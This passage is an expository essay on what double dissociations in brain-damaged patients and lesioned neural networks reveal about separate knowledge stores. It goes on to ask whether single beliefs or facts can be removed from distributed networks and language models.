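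Shallice's test exposes the artefact by comparing the two patients on each task, instead of each patient's two scores. Patient A beats Patient B on both tasks, as you would expect if A had more of one resource. If A had done better on Task I and B on Task II, a single resource could not explain the scores, provided that having more of it never makes anyone worse at either task. Some researchers instead require each patient's better score to be in the normal range. Davies points out that this does not quite solve the problem, since a score just inside the range may not differ significantly from one just outside it.

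J.J. and P.S., the two patients who named the same drawings, meet Shallice's test. J.J. did much better than P.S. on animals but much worse on most other things, so their problems cannot be mild and severe forms of the same loss.

In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argued that double dissociations were the wrong thing to look for, because a single process can produce the same pattern. The usual reasoning also assumes selective influence, roughly that each injury or experimental change acts on one process and leaves the others alone. They thought most psychologists at the time would reject that assumption.

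They proposed looking for a "reversed association". If a single quantity determines the scores on two tasks, and each score only rises or only falls as that quantity increases, then a graph of one score against the other must be a line that only rises or only falls. A reversed association is any pattern that does both. For example, one patient might score 40 and 80 on the two tasks, another 80 and 40, and a healthy person 95 on both. The line falls from the first patient to the second, then rises to the healthy person. Kadlec and van Rooij agree that this pattern is enough to infer at least two processes.

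But evidence for two processes is not evidence that knowledge is stored in two places. The graph shows that the people tested differ in at least two ways that matter for the tasks. Davies describes a system with two modules that both contribute to both tasks, though Task I depends more on one module and Task II more on the other. Partial damage to either module then harms mainly one task, and the two kinds of damage together produce a double dissociation that passes Shallice's test.

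The condition that more is never worse can also fail. Ganis and Chater's example was a network that draws spirals when its feedback is weak and loops when it is strong, so damage that changes the feedback can remove either skill.

### How small the difference can be

Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagined two tasks that share all their machinery except for one tiny component each. Destroying one component or the other would produce an extreme double dissociation. He compared this with allergies, where one person can eat peanuts but not prawns and another the reverse. Someone who knew nothing of anatomy might wrongly infer that people have separate digestive systems for the two foods.

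A double dissociation can occur even when neither task has even a tiny component of its own. Chater's example is an athlete with blisters from too much javelin practice, which spoil his javelin throwing but not his shot put. Another athlete has blisters from the shot and can still throw the javelin. Both events use the whole body and the same hand, but they put pressure on different parts of the skin.

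Damage can also separate two tasks when people can work around it in only one of them. Most people stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. If you injure that hand, you can pick fruit with your left but can't write well with it. If you injure your legs, you can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. The double dissociation comes entirely from how people adapt to the injury.

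In all these examples, most of what the lost skill depended on is still there. The javelin thrower, for instance, still knows how to throw. Similarly, a patient who cannot name animals may have lost a small component needed only for naming animals and kept the knowledge that naming them draws on. A double dissociation between answers on two tests shows that the output standard can be met selectively, but not that the trace standard has been met.

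Other critics object to how researchers select cases. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, repeatedly damaged a single-route network, at random and always to the same degree, and found apparent double dissociations among the most extreme results. They compared the researcher to a neurologist in an emergency ward, where most head injuries produce no interesting pattern and journals report the rare patients whose injuries do. If researchers collect enough extreme cases, some will show opposite deficits by chance.

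Davies used a later simulation of this kind to estimate that two randomly damaged copies of a single-route network would form a strict double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million. That figure is weaker evidence against chance when a researcher has searched thousands of cases for a pair of opposites, because the pair was not drawn at random. Warrington and Shallice's four patients are harder to explain by chance, since they had all had the same infection and all did worse on living things. If the differences between patients were random, there would be no reason to expect the type of illness to go with the type of loss.

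Researchers can also protect the assumption of modularity from awkward cases. If a patient has trouble with both tasks, they can say that the injury damaged two modules and exclude the patient. They then look for purer cases, but the definition of a pure case differs between rival theories, so the list of reasons for excluding patients keeps growing. If a supposedly pure case turns out to contain a further split, they can divide the module in two, and the method has no rule for when to stop.

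Even when a system has modules, double dissociations may not identify them. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, researchers damaged a simple electrical system one part at a time and argued that the resulting double dissociations typically would not reveal a system's modules.

### The best explanation

Most of these objections show that separate stores do not follow logically from a double dissociation. Davies replies that nobody should have expected them to. A theory that explains some evidence has to go beyond it, so the evidence can never guarantee that the theory is true. In his view, neuropsychologists choose the best explanation, as other scientists do. Max Coltheart, a founder of the field, has described the inference the same way.

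This account of the history is a little generous. Teuber wrote that "conclusive proof" required a double dissociation. By 1988 Shallice was complaining that colleagues treated explanations in terms of separate subsystems as "almost having the force of a logical inference". Magnuson (2023) recalls that double dissociations were long considered a gold standard for establishing modules.

It is much more convincing as an account of how the argument ought to work, and Davies uses Bayes' theorem to show how much a double dissociation can contribute. According to the theorem, the odds between two theories after new evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if one theory is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

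Davies imagines a simplified brain with two regions, and patients who each have damage to one region. If a single system spread over both regions performs both tasks, Davies sets the probability that two patients will show a double dissociation at 0.001. If there are two systems, there is an even chance that both extend over the whole brain, in which case the probability is still 0.001. Otherwise each system has its own region, and the probability is 0.1 if the patients have damage in different regions and zero if in the same one.

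If nobody knows where the damage is, and the two possibilities are equally likely, the average probability of the result under the theory of two systems is 0.0255, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5 in favour of two systems. If scans show damage in different regions, the average rises to 0.0505 and the ratio to 50.5. So the requirement that later researchers dropped from Teuber's definition was worth keeping. But the requirement adds nothing if there is an even chance that the two systems have swapped places in one of the patients.

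A ratio of 25.5 may still not be enough to make two systems more likely than not. If other evidence had put the odds at 100 to 1 against two systems, the odds would now be about 4 to 1 against.

The figures are only illustrations, and the result depends heavily on the rival theory. In Davies's single system, as in Lashley's account of the maze, the location of the damage makes no difference. But a rival theory could propose a single store in which some regions matter more for animals and others for tools. Such a store might easily produce a double dissociation when patients have damage in different regions. If the probability of a double dissociation under this theory were 0.05, the likelihood ratio would be 0.0505 divided by 0.05, or 1.01, and the double dissociation would be almost no evidence for separate systems. Davies warns that evidence which favours a theory over one competitor may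 not favour it over the rest.

Chater and Davies disagree less than their titles suggest. Chater accepts that patients can provide important evidence about the mind, and that even a single dissociation can be powerful, as K.F.'s was, if whole classes of theory cannot reproduce it. He denies that double dissociations generally reveal modules, and Davies says there was never a rule that they do. They differ mainly in how much they expect to learn from future double dissociations.

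### Selective loss without separate stores

If the tests are fair, a double dissociation shows that damage can impair performance on one kind of knowledge while sparing performance on another. It doesn't show that the brain stored the two kinds separately, because selective loss can occur without separate stores.

Shallice gave an example from vision in which one patient can see things 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not 15 degrees, and another has the opposite problem. This is a double dissociation, but the cells that handle the two positions are parts of one continuous map, not separate modules. You could still remove a person's sight at 15 degrees by destroying the right patch of the map.

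Selective loss therefore requires only that some parts of a store matter more for one thing than for another. Knowledge of animals could be like a patch of the visual map, with knowledge of other living things nearby. Damage there would remove knowledge of most animals and some other living things, without a sharp boundary between what is lost and what is spared. That would fit P.S., who had trouble with vegetables as well as animals.

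Two systems can also be separate even if no injury damages only one of them. Coltheart accepts that the mind could have distinct modules that do not occupy distinct places in the brain, and that almost any injury would then affect many or all of them. He concludes from this that facts about brain activity cannot confirm or refute a theory of the mind. Davies answers that such a theory by itself does not predict the effects of brain damage either, so anyone who uses evidence from patients is already making assumptions about the brain.

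If two systems were mixed together cell by cell, a stroke could never remove one and spare the other, so comparing stroke patients would not reveal that there were two. Choosing which cells to destroy might still separate them. Nobody can do that in a patient, but a researcher can delete any unit or connection in an artificial network.

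## Can damage to a distributed network remove one category?

A network can lose nearly all its knowledge of living things even if it has no part reserved for them. Farah and McClelland (1991) showed this in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* with a small artificial network that linked the names of twenty things to their pictures. They were testing whether Warrington's theory of sensory and functional knowledge could explain category-specific deficits, including those that seemed to contradict it.

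### Visual and functional units

The network had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 semantic units, which stood for aspects of a thing's meaning. Of the semantic units, 60 were visual and 20 were functional. Signals could travel in both directions within and between these groups, except that the name and picture units had no direct connection, so the network could name a picture only through the semantic units.

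The proportions came from the test in which students underlined descriptions in dictionary entries. On average they found 2.68 visual and 0.35 functional descriptions for each living thing, and 1.57 visual and 1.11 functional descriptions for each nonliving thing. Overall, they found about three visual descriptions for every functional one.

Farah and McClelland made up ten living and ten nonliving things, each a random pattern of +1s and −1s over all the name and picture units and some of the semantic units. Living things used an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and nonliving things used 9.4 and 6.7. The two categories did not differ in any other way.

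During training, the program also shrank every weight by 2% after each pass through the examples. This spreads each association over more of the network, so that it doesn't depend mainly on a few strong connections.

Farah and McClelland then destroyed a random share of either the visual or the functional semantic units. They repeated each lesion five times, starting from an intact copy of the network each time. An answer counted as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to the pattern for any of the other 19 things, so guessing would have scored about 5%.

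| Share of units destroyed | Visual damage: living things correct | Visual damage: nonliving things correct | Functional damage: living things correct | Functional damage: nonliving things correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 86% | 91% | 100% | 93% |
| 60% | 70% | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| 80% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 87% |
| 99% | 5% | 73% | 100% | 73% |

Severe visual damage to the network produced scores much like those of J.B.R., who could define 8% of living things and 79% of objects from their names. The network matched the opposite deficit less closely. J.J. could name only 20% of the non-animal items he saw, but the network never scored below 73% on nonliving things.

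The effects went in the same direction when Farah and McClelland halved or doubled the training, stopped shrinking the weights, or gave the network 40 semantic units of each kind. Without the shrinking, damage did much more harm overall.

Neither lesion removed one category cleanly. The visual damage that reduced the network's accuracy on living things to the level of guessing also made it get more than a quarter of the nonliving things wrong. After functional damage, the network still got every living thing right, so its answers showed no collateral damage, but the activity of its semantic units did. Farah and McClelland measured how well that activity matched the correct pattern, on a scale where the undamaged network scored 1. After the most severe functional damage, the match for living things was only 0.40.

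### Losing what the lesion did not touch

Warrington's theory could not easily explain patients who knew as little about what animals do as about how they look. Farah and McClelland tested whether visual damage alone could impair both kinds of knowledge by destroying only visual units and examining the functional ones. With 99% of the visual units destroyed, the match with the correct functional pattern had fallen to 0.81 for nonliving things and 0.65 for living things.

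This happens because each unit in the network needs support from the others in its pattern. A typical living thing has about sixteen visual units and two functional ones. If you destroy the visual units, the two functional units lose most of the signals that normally help switch them on. A typical nonliving thing still has about seven functional units, which can support one another. Farah and McClelland describe this as a need for a "critical mass" of working units.

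Some of the lost functional knowledge was arguably still in the network. The lesion had spared all the connections between functional units and names, but the network could no longer fully use them. In that respect, the damage was more like suppression than removal.

Another of their simulations weakens the test that Warrington and Shallice used to distinguish lost knowledge from inaccessible knowledge. In 1988, McCarthy and Warrington described a patient who could identify 94% of living things from pictures but only 33% from spoken words. He did well on nonliving things with both. They suggested that the brain might have a separate store for each combination of category and type of input.

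Farah and McClelland reproduced the pattern by cutting the connections that ran from names to visual semantic units. With all of these connections cut, the network recognised every picture and 80% of the names of nonliving things, but none of the names of living things. The knowledge was still there, since the network could still use it to recognise pictures. Yet a network with this kind of damage failed on the same items every time, because some items depended more than others on the missing connections. Warrington and Shallice had taken consistent failure as a sign that knowledge had degraded.

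Noise in the semantic units would instead make the failed items vary from test to test, even though the fault was in the store. Consistency may therefore show whether the damage is fixed or fluctuating, but be little help in determining whether the knowledge is gone.

Cutting 80% of those connections impaired the network's recognition of nonliving things more than cutting all of them. The network recognised 66% of their names after the partial cut and 80% after the full one. Farah and McClelland attributed this to interference from the surviving connections, which sent misleading signals to the visual units and disrupted the support those units would otherwise have received from the functional units.

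Farah and McClelland's model shows that a category can be lost without having its own store. But they built the model with separate groups of visual and functional units, and their lesions damaged one group or the other. Someone who believes in modules could accept the result and say that the modules are divided by kind of information rather than by category.

### Concrete and abstract words

David Plaut and Tim Shallice studied a network without such a division while trying to explain deep dyslexia. People with this reading disorder, which follows brain damage, make errors of meaning such as reading "river" as "ocean". They usually read concrete words much better than abstract ones. P.W., for example, read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words. The only known exception was C.A.V., who read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words. He could read "applause" and "evidence"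 but not "milk" or "tree".

In *Deep Dyslexia* (1993), Plaut and Shallice trained a network to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. Half the words were concrete and half abstract, in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "rope" and "role". As they explained in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (1991), people find it easier to list facts about concrete things than about abstract ones. They therefore gave concrete words an average of 18.2 of the 98 possible semantic features, and abstract words an average of 4.7.

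The network processed every word through two pathways. A direct pathway ran from the letters through ten intermediate units to the semantic units, where it produced a rough version of the word's meaning. A clean-up pathway ran from the semantic units to ten further units and back, and changed the rough version towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Networks that settle into stable patterns in this way are called attractor networks.

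Plaut and Shallice made fifty random lesions of each size in each set of connections. When they removed a fifth of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units, the network read 53% of concrete words and 25% of abstract words on average. When they removed 70% of the connections from the semantic units to the clean-up units, it read 28% of concrete words and 43% of abstract ones. After smaller lesions in the clean-up pathway, reading accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of word.

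This is more than a resource artefact, because the network did better on concrete words after damage to the direct pathway than after severe damage to the clean-up pathway, and the reverse was true for abstract words. Plaut and Shallice's explanation is that concrete words have many features, so they engage the clean-up pathway strongly and can survive a poor start from the direct pathway. Abstract words get less help from clean-up and depend more on the direct pathway. Severe damage to clean-up therefore removes help that concrete words need, while the direct pathway can still handle many abstract words.

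In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), Plaut analysed this network further and argued that no separable components corresponded to the two deficits. Both pathways help with both kinds of word, and their specialisation developed during training. His comparison of individual lesions was more troubling for neuropsychology. Damage to the direct pathway mainly harmed abstract words and damage to the clean-up pathway mainly harmed concrete ones, but random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, as Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) report in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*.

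Two patients could therefore have equally large lesions in the same pathway and still show opposite deficits. A neurologist who saw only those two would find a double dissociation and could not know that most patients with the same damage showed only one of the patterns. Plaut warned that this was a problem for single-case studies.

### What happens in larger networks

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater suspected that results like these might depend on the size of the network. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1993), they trained a network to copy strings of eight binary digits, but to flip the last three digits if the first four were all 0s or all 1s. Copying was the rule for 224 strings, and the other 32 were exceptions. The network had 16 hidden units (units between the input and the output), about twice as many as the task required.

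Removing a single connection could cause errors almost entirely on the exceptions or entirely on the rule. Removing one connection produced error rates of 50% on the exceptions and 0.4% on the rule, while removing another produced error rates of 41.5% on the rule and zero on the exceptions. Each connection happened to have a large influence on the output, but neither was dedicated to storing the rule or the exceptions. The authors doubted that the same thing would happen in a network that distributed processing more evenly across its connections.

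Bullinaria and Chater (1995) tested this by damaging networks that had learned both a rule and its exceptions. Small networks showed a double dissociation, in which some damage made a network lose the exceptions and keep the rule, and other damage did the reverse. As the networks grew, only the first pattern remained. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) reviews these results and adds new simulations.

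Bullinaria explains the change with what can be called a contribution ratio. An output unit adds up the signals it receives, and each signal is a hidden unit's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the output unit. The ratio is one signal divided by the total.

Suppose that three hidden units contribute +6, −4 and +1 to an output unit. The total is 3, so the ratio of the first contribution to the total is 2. Removing that contribution changes the total to −3 and turns off an output unit that should be on. Now suppose that a hundred hidden units contribute +0.03 each. The total is again 3, but each ratio is 0.01, and you could remove any one unit without a noticeable effect.

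Bullinaria compared the ratios in two networks that had learned the same task, one with 30 hidden units and the other with 100. In the smaller network, many contributions were much larger than the total, so removing one could change the output greatly. In the larger network, very few were larger than the total. He concluded that a simulation might need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before its results were reliable.

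### Last learned, first lost

In a large enough network, how much random damage affects an item depends on how well the network has learned it. That depends partly on the other items it is trained on. In Bullinaria's network, which learned to read English words aloud, further training on "dint" improved performance on "tint" because both words needed similar changes to the weights. Training on "pint" made performance on "tint" worse because the "i" sounds different. Training on "comb" had little effect on "tint".

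Regular items therefore reinforce one another during training, while irregular ones are harder to learn. The network also learns frequent items better because it gets more practice with them. For both regular and frequent items, the total input to each output unit ends up further from the point at which the answer would change. Random damage gradually shrinks these totals towards zero, so the items with the smallest margins fail first. These are usually the ones the network learned last.

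Virginia Marchman had reported the opposite result in 1993. Damaging a network that had learned the past tenses of English verbs harmed its performance on regular verbs more than on irregular ones. But she had trained the network on irregular verbs up to fifteen times as often as on regular ones. Bullinaria reproduced her result by making irregular items frequent enough relative to regular ones, and argued that the difference in frequency caused it.

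The same manipulation can also bring back the double dissociation. When irregular items were about thirty times as frequent as regular ones, the advantage of frequency nearly balanced the advantage of regularity. Light damage then harmed mainly regular items, and heavy damage harmed mainly irregular ones. The balance point also differed between removing hidden units and removing connections. By adjusting the amount of each kind of damage, Bullinaria produced opposite deficits in a fully distributed network with 100 hidden units.

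Bullinaria thought such a careful balance might occur in real life. Irregular words tend to disappear from a language or become regular unless people use them often, so the ones that survive are mostly common. His view is therefore that distributed networks can produce double dissociations, but only if two factors have opposite effects and the damage is of suitable kinds and amounts.

### How far Plaut and Bullinaria disagree

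Bullinaria sees no conflict between his results and Plaut's double dissociation. Plaut's two lesions were in different parts of the network, and those parts mattered to different degrees for concrete and abstract words. Damage within each part had the effects Bullinaria would expect. In his view, the only disagreement is over whether to call the two parts modules, and he suggests avoiding the word to reduce confusion.

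This accounts well for the average effects of the two lesions, but not for the opposite deficits that Plaut found after random damage to a single pathway. Those may be due to the network's small size, a problem Bullinaria warned about. The intermediate and clean-up layers had only ten units each, so a few influential units could have determined which words a particular lesion harmed.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network with no hidden layers. It had 51 units for letters, connected directly to 113 semantic units, which were also connected to one another. The network learned 60 concrete and 20 abstract words. The researchers trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. They treated the 100 damaged networks as simulated patients.

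After damage to the connections from letters to meanings, most of the networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. This reproduced Plaut's finding that damage in one place can cause opposite deficits. Damage to the connections among semantic units almost always harmed concrete words more.

The replication shows that the result does not require hidden layers, but it doesn't answer the objection about size. A four-letter word switches on only four of the letter units, so each semantic unit gets its direct input through just four connections, and losing one could easily have a large effect. Malharin and colleagues also counted any network that did worse on concrete words as an example of the rarer deficit, however small the difference. A few such cases among a hundred randomly damaged networks could be the kind of chance extremes that Juola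 and Plunkett described.

The one-sided result is more informative, because chance would not favour the same kind of word in nearly every network. Nobody had assigned concrete words to the connections among semantic units. Malharin and colleagues tentatively suggest that concrete words share more features with one another, so the network learned to use these connections to tell them apart. If so, training had made concrete words depend more on these connections than other words did, and damage there could impair them more.

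### Features that go together

Widespread damage can affect one category more than another. Alzheimer's disease damages many parts of the brain, yet some patients have category-specific deficits. Gonnerman, Andersen and colleagues (1997) proposed that this happens because categories differ in how many of their features occur together and how many distinguish one member from another. As in Tyler and Moss's theory, features that occur together can support one another after damage.

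Devlin, Gonnerman and colleagues (1998) tested the idea in a network with no separate parts for particular categories. Damage produced category-specific deficits, mainly because natural kinds and artefacts differed in how their correlated features were distributed. The pattern also changed as the damage progressed, in a way consistent with existing patient data. Two patients with opposite deficits might therefore have the same disease at different stages. Bullinaria cites this model as an example of a resource artefact, which would make the opposite deficits poor evidence for two stores.

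### The same place, a different kind of damage

Many of the patients with the clearest loss of knowledge about living things had herpes encephalitis. Semantic dementia damages much the same part of the brain but rarely has this effect. In semantic dementia, the front of the temporal lobes slowly wastes away, and people lose their knowledge of what words and things mean. Among 30 such patients in carefully controlled studies, only one did worse on living things than on artefacts.

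Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007), in *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things*, compared seven patients with each disease. They chose patients who were about equally good at matching spoken words to pictures, so that a difference in overall severity could not explain the results.

| Average score | Herpes encephalitis | Semantic dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words to pictures | 90% | 86% |
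| Naming animals | 72% | 48% |
| Naming artefacts | 93% | 44% |
| Giving specific names for animals | 28% | 26% |
| Giving specific names for artefacts | 34% | 27% |

The encephalitis patients were significantly worse at naming animals than artefacts, but the dementia patients were not. On a longer naming test, six of the seven encephalitis patients individually showed the difference.

To explain this, the researchers damaged a network in two ways at the same place. The network linked what things look like to their names and verbal descriptions through a layer of hidden units that helped represent every concept. It learned 30 living things and 30 artefacts. Different types of living things shared more features than different types of artefacts did. For example, a bird and a fish both have eyes and move, while a car and a boat had little in common.

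To imitate semantic dementia, the researchers removed connections to, from and within the hidden layer. This impaired the network about equally on living things and artefacts. To imitate encephalitis, they kept all those connections but changed their weights by random amounts, and the network became consistently worse at naming living things than artefacts.

Random changes distort the patterns in the hidden layer without weakening them. The patterns for fox and dog are similar, so a slightly distorted fox pattern can resemble the one for dog, but a slightly distorted car pattern is still far from the one for boat. Removing connections also weakens the signals, and similarity can then help. A weak signal for a fox may still bring the network near the animal patterns, though perhaps to the wrong animal, while a weak signal for a car may not bring it near any pattern. After this kind of damage,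 the network makes about as many errors with artefacts as with animals.

Lambon Ralph and colleagues admit that they chose the random changes because they expected these to produce the right pattern. They therefore derived three new predictions from the model and tested them on the patients.

1. Patients with semantic dementia should produce fewer names at the same level of comprehension, because their signals are weaker. They did.
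2. Patients with encephalitis should more often give the name of a similar thing, such as "dog" for a fox, while those with dementia should more often say nothing or just "animal". This was also the case.
3. The difference between animals and artefacts should largely disappear when patients have to give specific names, such as "kingfisher" or "Rolls-Royce", because makes of car resemble one another as much as kinds of bird do. The encephalitis patients scored 28% and 34%, which was not a significant difference.

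The authors concluded from the last result that these patients "do not really have a category-specific impairment at all". They argue that the patients have trouble telling similar things apart, and that animals are more similar to one another than artefacts are. A test of seven people could easily miss a modest difference, but the difference here was 6 percentage points, much less than the 21 in the ordinary naming test, and the scores were high enough for a difference to show.

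The link between the two kinds of damage in the network and the two diseases is less certain. The diseases affect overlapping but not identical areas. Encephalitis does more harm towards the middle of the brain and often affects the frontal lobes too. It is also sudden, and the patients in this study had at least eighteen months to recover before their tests. Lambon Ralph and colleagues suggest that the distorted patterns may partly reflect relearning. They did not try to explain every published case, and confusion among similar things would not by itself explain why J.J. could name 91% of animals but few artefacts.

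### Damage has to match a difference between categories

In all of these simulations, damage reliably caused selective loss only when it acted on something that differed between the categories. For Farah and McClelland, this difference was the share of visual features, and for Plaut, the number of features of any kind. Bullinaria's networks lost items according to frequency and regularity, and distorting the weights most affected items that resembled one another.

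Suppose Farah and McClelland had divided their ten living things into two groups of five at random. The groups would have had about the same number of visual and functional units, so random damage to either kind of unit would have harmed both groups equally on average. A particular lesion might have harmed one group more, but a second lesion of the same kind would have been just as likely to harm the other more.

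Even when a suitable difference exists, the damage impairs whatever has the vulnerable property, regardless of category, so the removal can only be as selective as the match between that property and the category. An artefact that people know mainly by its appearance will be impaired along with the animals, which is how Warrington explained J.B.R.'s trouble with gemstones. An animal with unusually rich functional associations may be spared.

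This makes crude damage a poor way to remove a single fact. The fact that Joan Pettifer kept a heron probably has about the same frequency, richness and mixture of features as many other facts about lighthouse keepers, so weakening a whole pathway would harm them all.

But most of these researchers chose a group of units or connections and then damaged it at random. In Bullinaria and Chater's small network, removing one specifically chosen connection caused many errors on the rule and none on the exceptions. No single connection would have that effect in a large network where each connection contributes little. Someone would have to find many connections whose combined removal harmed one item and whose effects on everything else cancelled out.

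## Is each thing a network knows a separate item that could be taken out?

Anyone who looks for the connections that store one item of knowledge assumes that the network has separate items. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that some networks have no separate items. They concluded that if human memory works like one of these networks, nobody has ever believed anything.

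Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for an assumption behind the way people ordinarily talk about beliefs, which is that each belief is a separate state with its own content and its own effects. For example, Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. That would be odd, but it makes sense. In another example, a butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train, and Inspector Clouseau concludes that he is lying. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, and common sense assumes there is a fact about which of these beliefs led him to his conclusion.

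Their argument runs as follows.

1. Common sense is committed to propositional modularity.
2. In a network with widely distributed storage, no separate state corresponds to a single proposition.
3. If such networks are the right account of memory itself, and not just of the hardware it runs on, nothing in the mind is enough like a belief to count as one.

Beliefs would then turn out not to exist, like caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought heat consisted of. Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that this would follow if the networks were the right account, not that they were. They admitted that the third step calls for judgement, since astronomers rejected Ptolemy's theory of the planets without concluding that there were no planets.

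Some critics reject the first step. Egan (1995) argued in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that common sense includes no real view about how the mind is built. Quantum physics does not vindicate our everyday idea of tables and chairs, but nobody infers that tables and chairs don't exist. Bogdan holds that people talk about beliefs to share information about one another, and that this talk was never a theory of the mind's mechanisms. Either reply might defend the existence of beliefs, but whether you can remove one from a network depends on the second step.

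### Sixteen statements and one more

To illustrate that step, Ramsey and colleagues built Network A to classify sixteen statements about dogs, cats and fish as true or false. It had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They encoded each statement as a string of sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true statements and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". The trained network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither statement was in its training set.

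The network stored all this knowledge in 68 weights and 5 biases (fixed numbers that units add to their inputs). Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no part of Network B stood for the extra belief.

Ramsey and colleagues thought Clouseau's question had no answer here either. Many weights contribute to every verdict, so it makes no sense to ask whether the network used "Dogs have fur" in judging something else. Countless other networks would also accept "Dogs have fur", but Ramsey and colleagues saw no feature of the weights that all these networks would share.

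The comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks because training usually starts from random weights, and two networks with different starting weights will differ throughout even if they learn the same statements. A fairer test would continue training Network A with the seventeenth statement added. Each weight would change a little, and subtracting those changes would remove the new belief and restore the old network exactly. This would work only for that network at that moment, though. If it had since learned other things, the subtraction might damage them.

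### Could the belief be there in another form?

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether their networks stored facts separately in a way nobody had noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the right addresses could erase that sentence and leave the others intact. The researchers conceded that a network might have a similar hidden code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they left it to their critics to show that one was likely.

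Some critics looked for beliefs in the activations, because each statement produces its own pattern in the four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last longer than activations. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, whereas a network has only one pattern of activation at a time.

The pattern for one concept may also vary with its context. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, held that the numbers in such networks correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, discusses Smolensky's example of coffee. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves something like hot brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee leaves a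 different pattern. The network has a family of similar patterns for coffee, so an engineer who deleted one might leave the others.

Smolensky and the philosopher Andy Clark nevertheless defended the view that such networks can have beliefs. Two networks with very different weights may still group the same statements together in their activations, and a higher-level description could pick out what they share. Clark also argued that a single belief can have its own effects even when many beliefs share the same storage, a position he called "dog-legged realism", according to Stich. Stich and Ted Warfield responded in *Reply to Clark and Smolensky*. A shared pattern helps answer the objection that networks with the same belief have nothing in common, but two networks can be alike in some respect without either having a part that could be removed.

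Another suggestion is that a lasting belief is a disposition, the network's tendency to produce a certain pattern when it receives a certain input. The network has this tendency even when it isn't receiving the input, just as a sugar cube is soluble even while it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues objected that the same weights produce all these tendencies, so nobody could say that one contributed to a conclusion while another did not. We ordinarily think this can be said of Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train.

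That may be a good objection to calling the tendencies beliefs, but it matters less for removal, because losing one tendency and keeping the others does not require them to be separate parts. Similarly, you can take the squeak out of a door, though the squeak is not one of its parts.

Forster and Saidel (1994) argued in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* that facts in shared storage need not all be active together, and offered a model as a counterexample. In the earlier network about apes, for instance, unit C is off for gorillas, so its weight, which carries part of the fact about chimpanzees, has no effect on the network's answer about gorillas. An opponent can reply that this part of the fact is not truly distributed. That makes little difference to someone who wants to remove the fact, because a separable part is useful whether or not we call the storage distributed.

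Haybron (2000) argued that if there is a problem with explaining a network's behaviour by selected pieces of its knowledge, it arises because the pieces share the same storage, not because each one is spread out. A fact spread over a thousand weights would be easy to delete if the network used those weights for nothing else.

Network B happens to contain weights that only one statement uses. The code for "have eggs", 11001000, starts with two 1s where all sixteen original statements have 0s. An input of 0 adds nothing to the units it feeds, so the eight weights from those two input units don't affect the other sixteen answers. But for "Fish have eggs", those weights can give the four hidden units any input. If you set them so that the hidden units respond as they do to "Fish have legs", which the network rejects, it will reject "Fish have eggs" too.

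By the output standard, this removes the seventeenth belief and leaves the other sixteen intact. It could also change the network's guesses about whether dogs and cats have eggs, and it doesn't undo any changes that training on "Fish have eggs" made to the other 60 weights. So the extra belief can be changed separately, even though the example was supposed to show that it had no place of its own. The same method would not work for "Dogs have fur", because none of the sixteen original statements has an input unit to itself. Whether some other change would work depends on the algebra of overlapping storage.

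### What else has to go?

Suppose Henry has forgotten where the keys are but still remembers putting them next to the milk. He can work out that they are in the refrigerator, so it is doubtful that he has lost the information, even if the original memory is completely gone. The same problem would arise in a network that stored every fact in its own unit, because a deleted fact might still be inferred from the others.

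Suppose we delete "Paris is the capital of France" from a language model but keep "The French president works in the capital" and "The Élysée is in Paris". Those two facts alone don't imply the deleted one, but the model probably also knows that the president works at the Élysée. Together the three facts imply that Paris is the capital, because a building cannot be in two cities.

A correct deletion therefore has to remove at least one of the three supporting facts as well, and logic alone does not determine which. Philosophers call this problem belief revision, and Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that anyone who edits a model faces it too. Under the classical theory, known as AGM after its authors' initials, an agent should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, but philosophers have not agreed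 on a standard for choosing them. One cautious rule is to keep only the facts that every equally good option would keep. Here the options are to drop the first fact, the second or the third. Each fact is dropped in one of these options, so the rule would delete all three.

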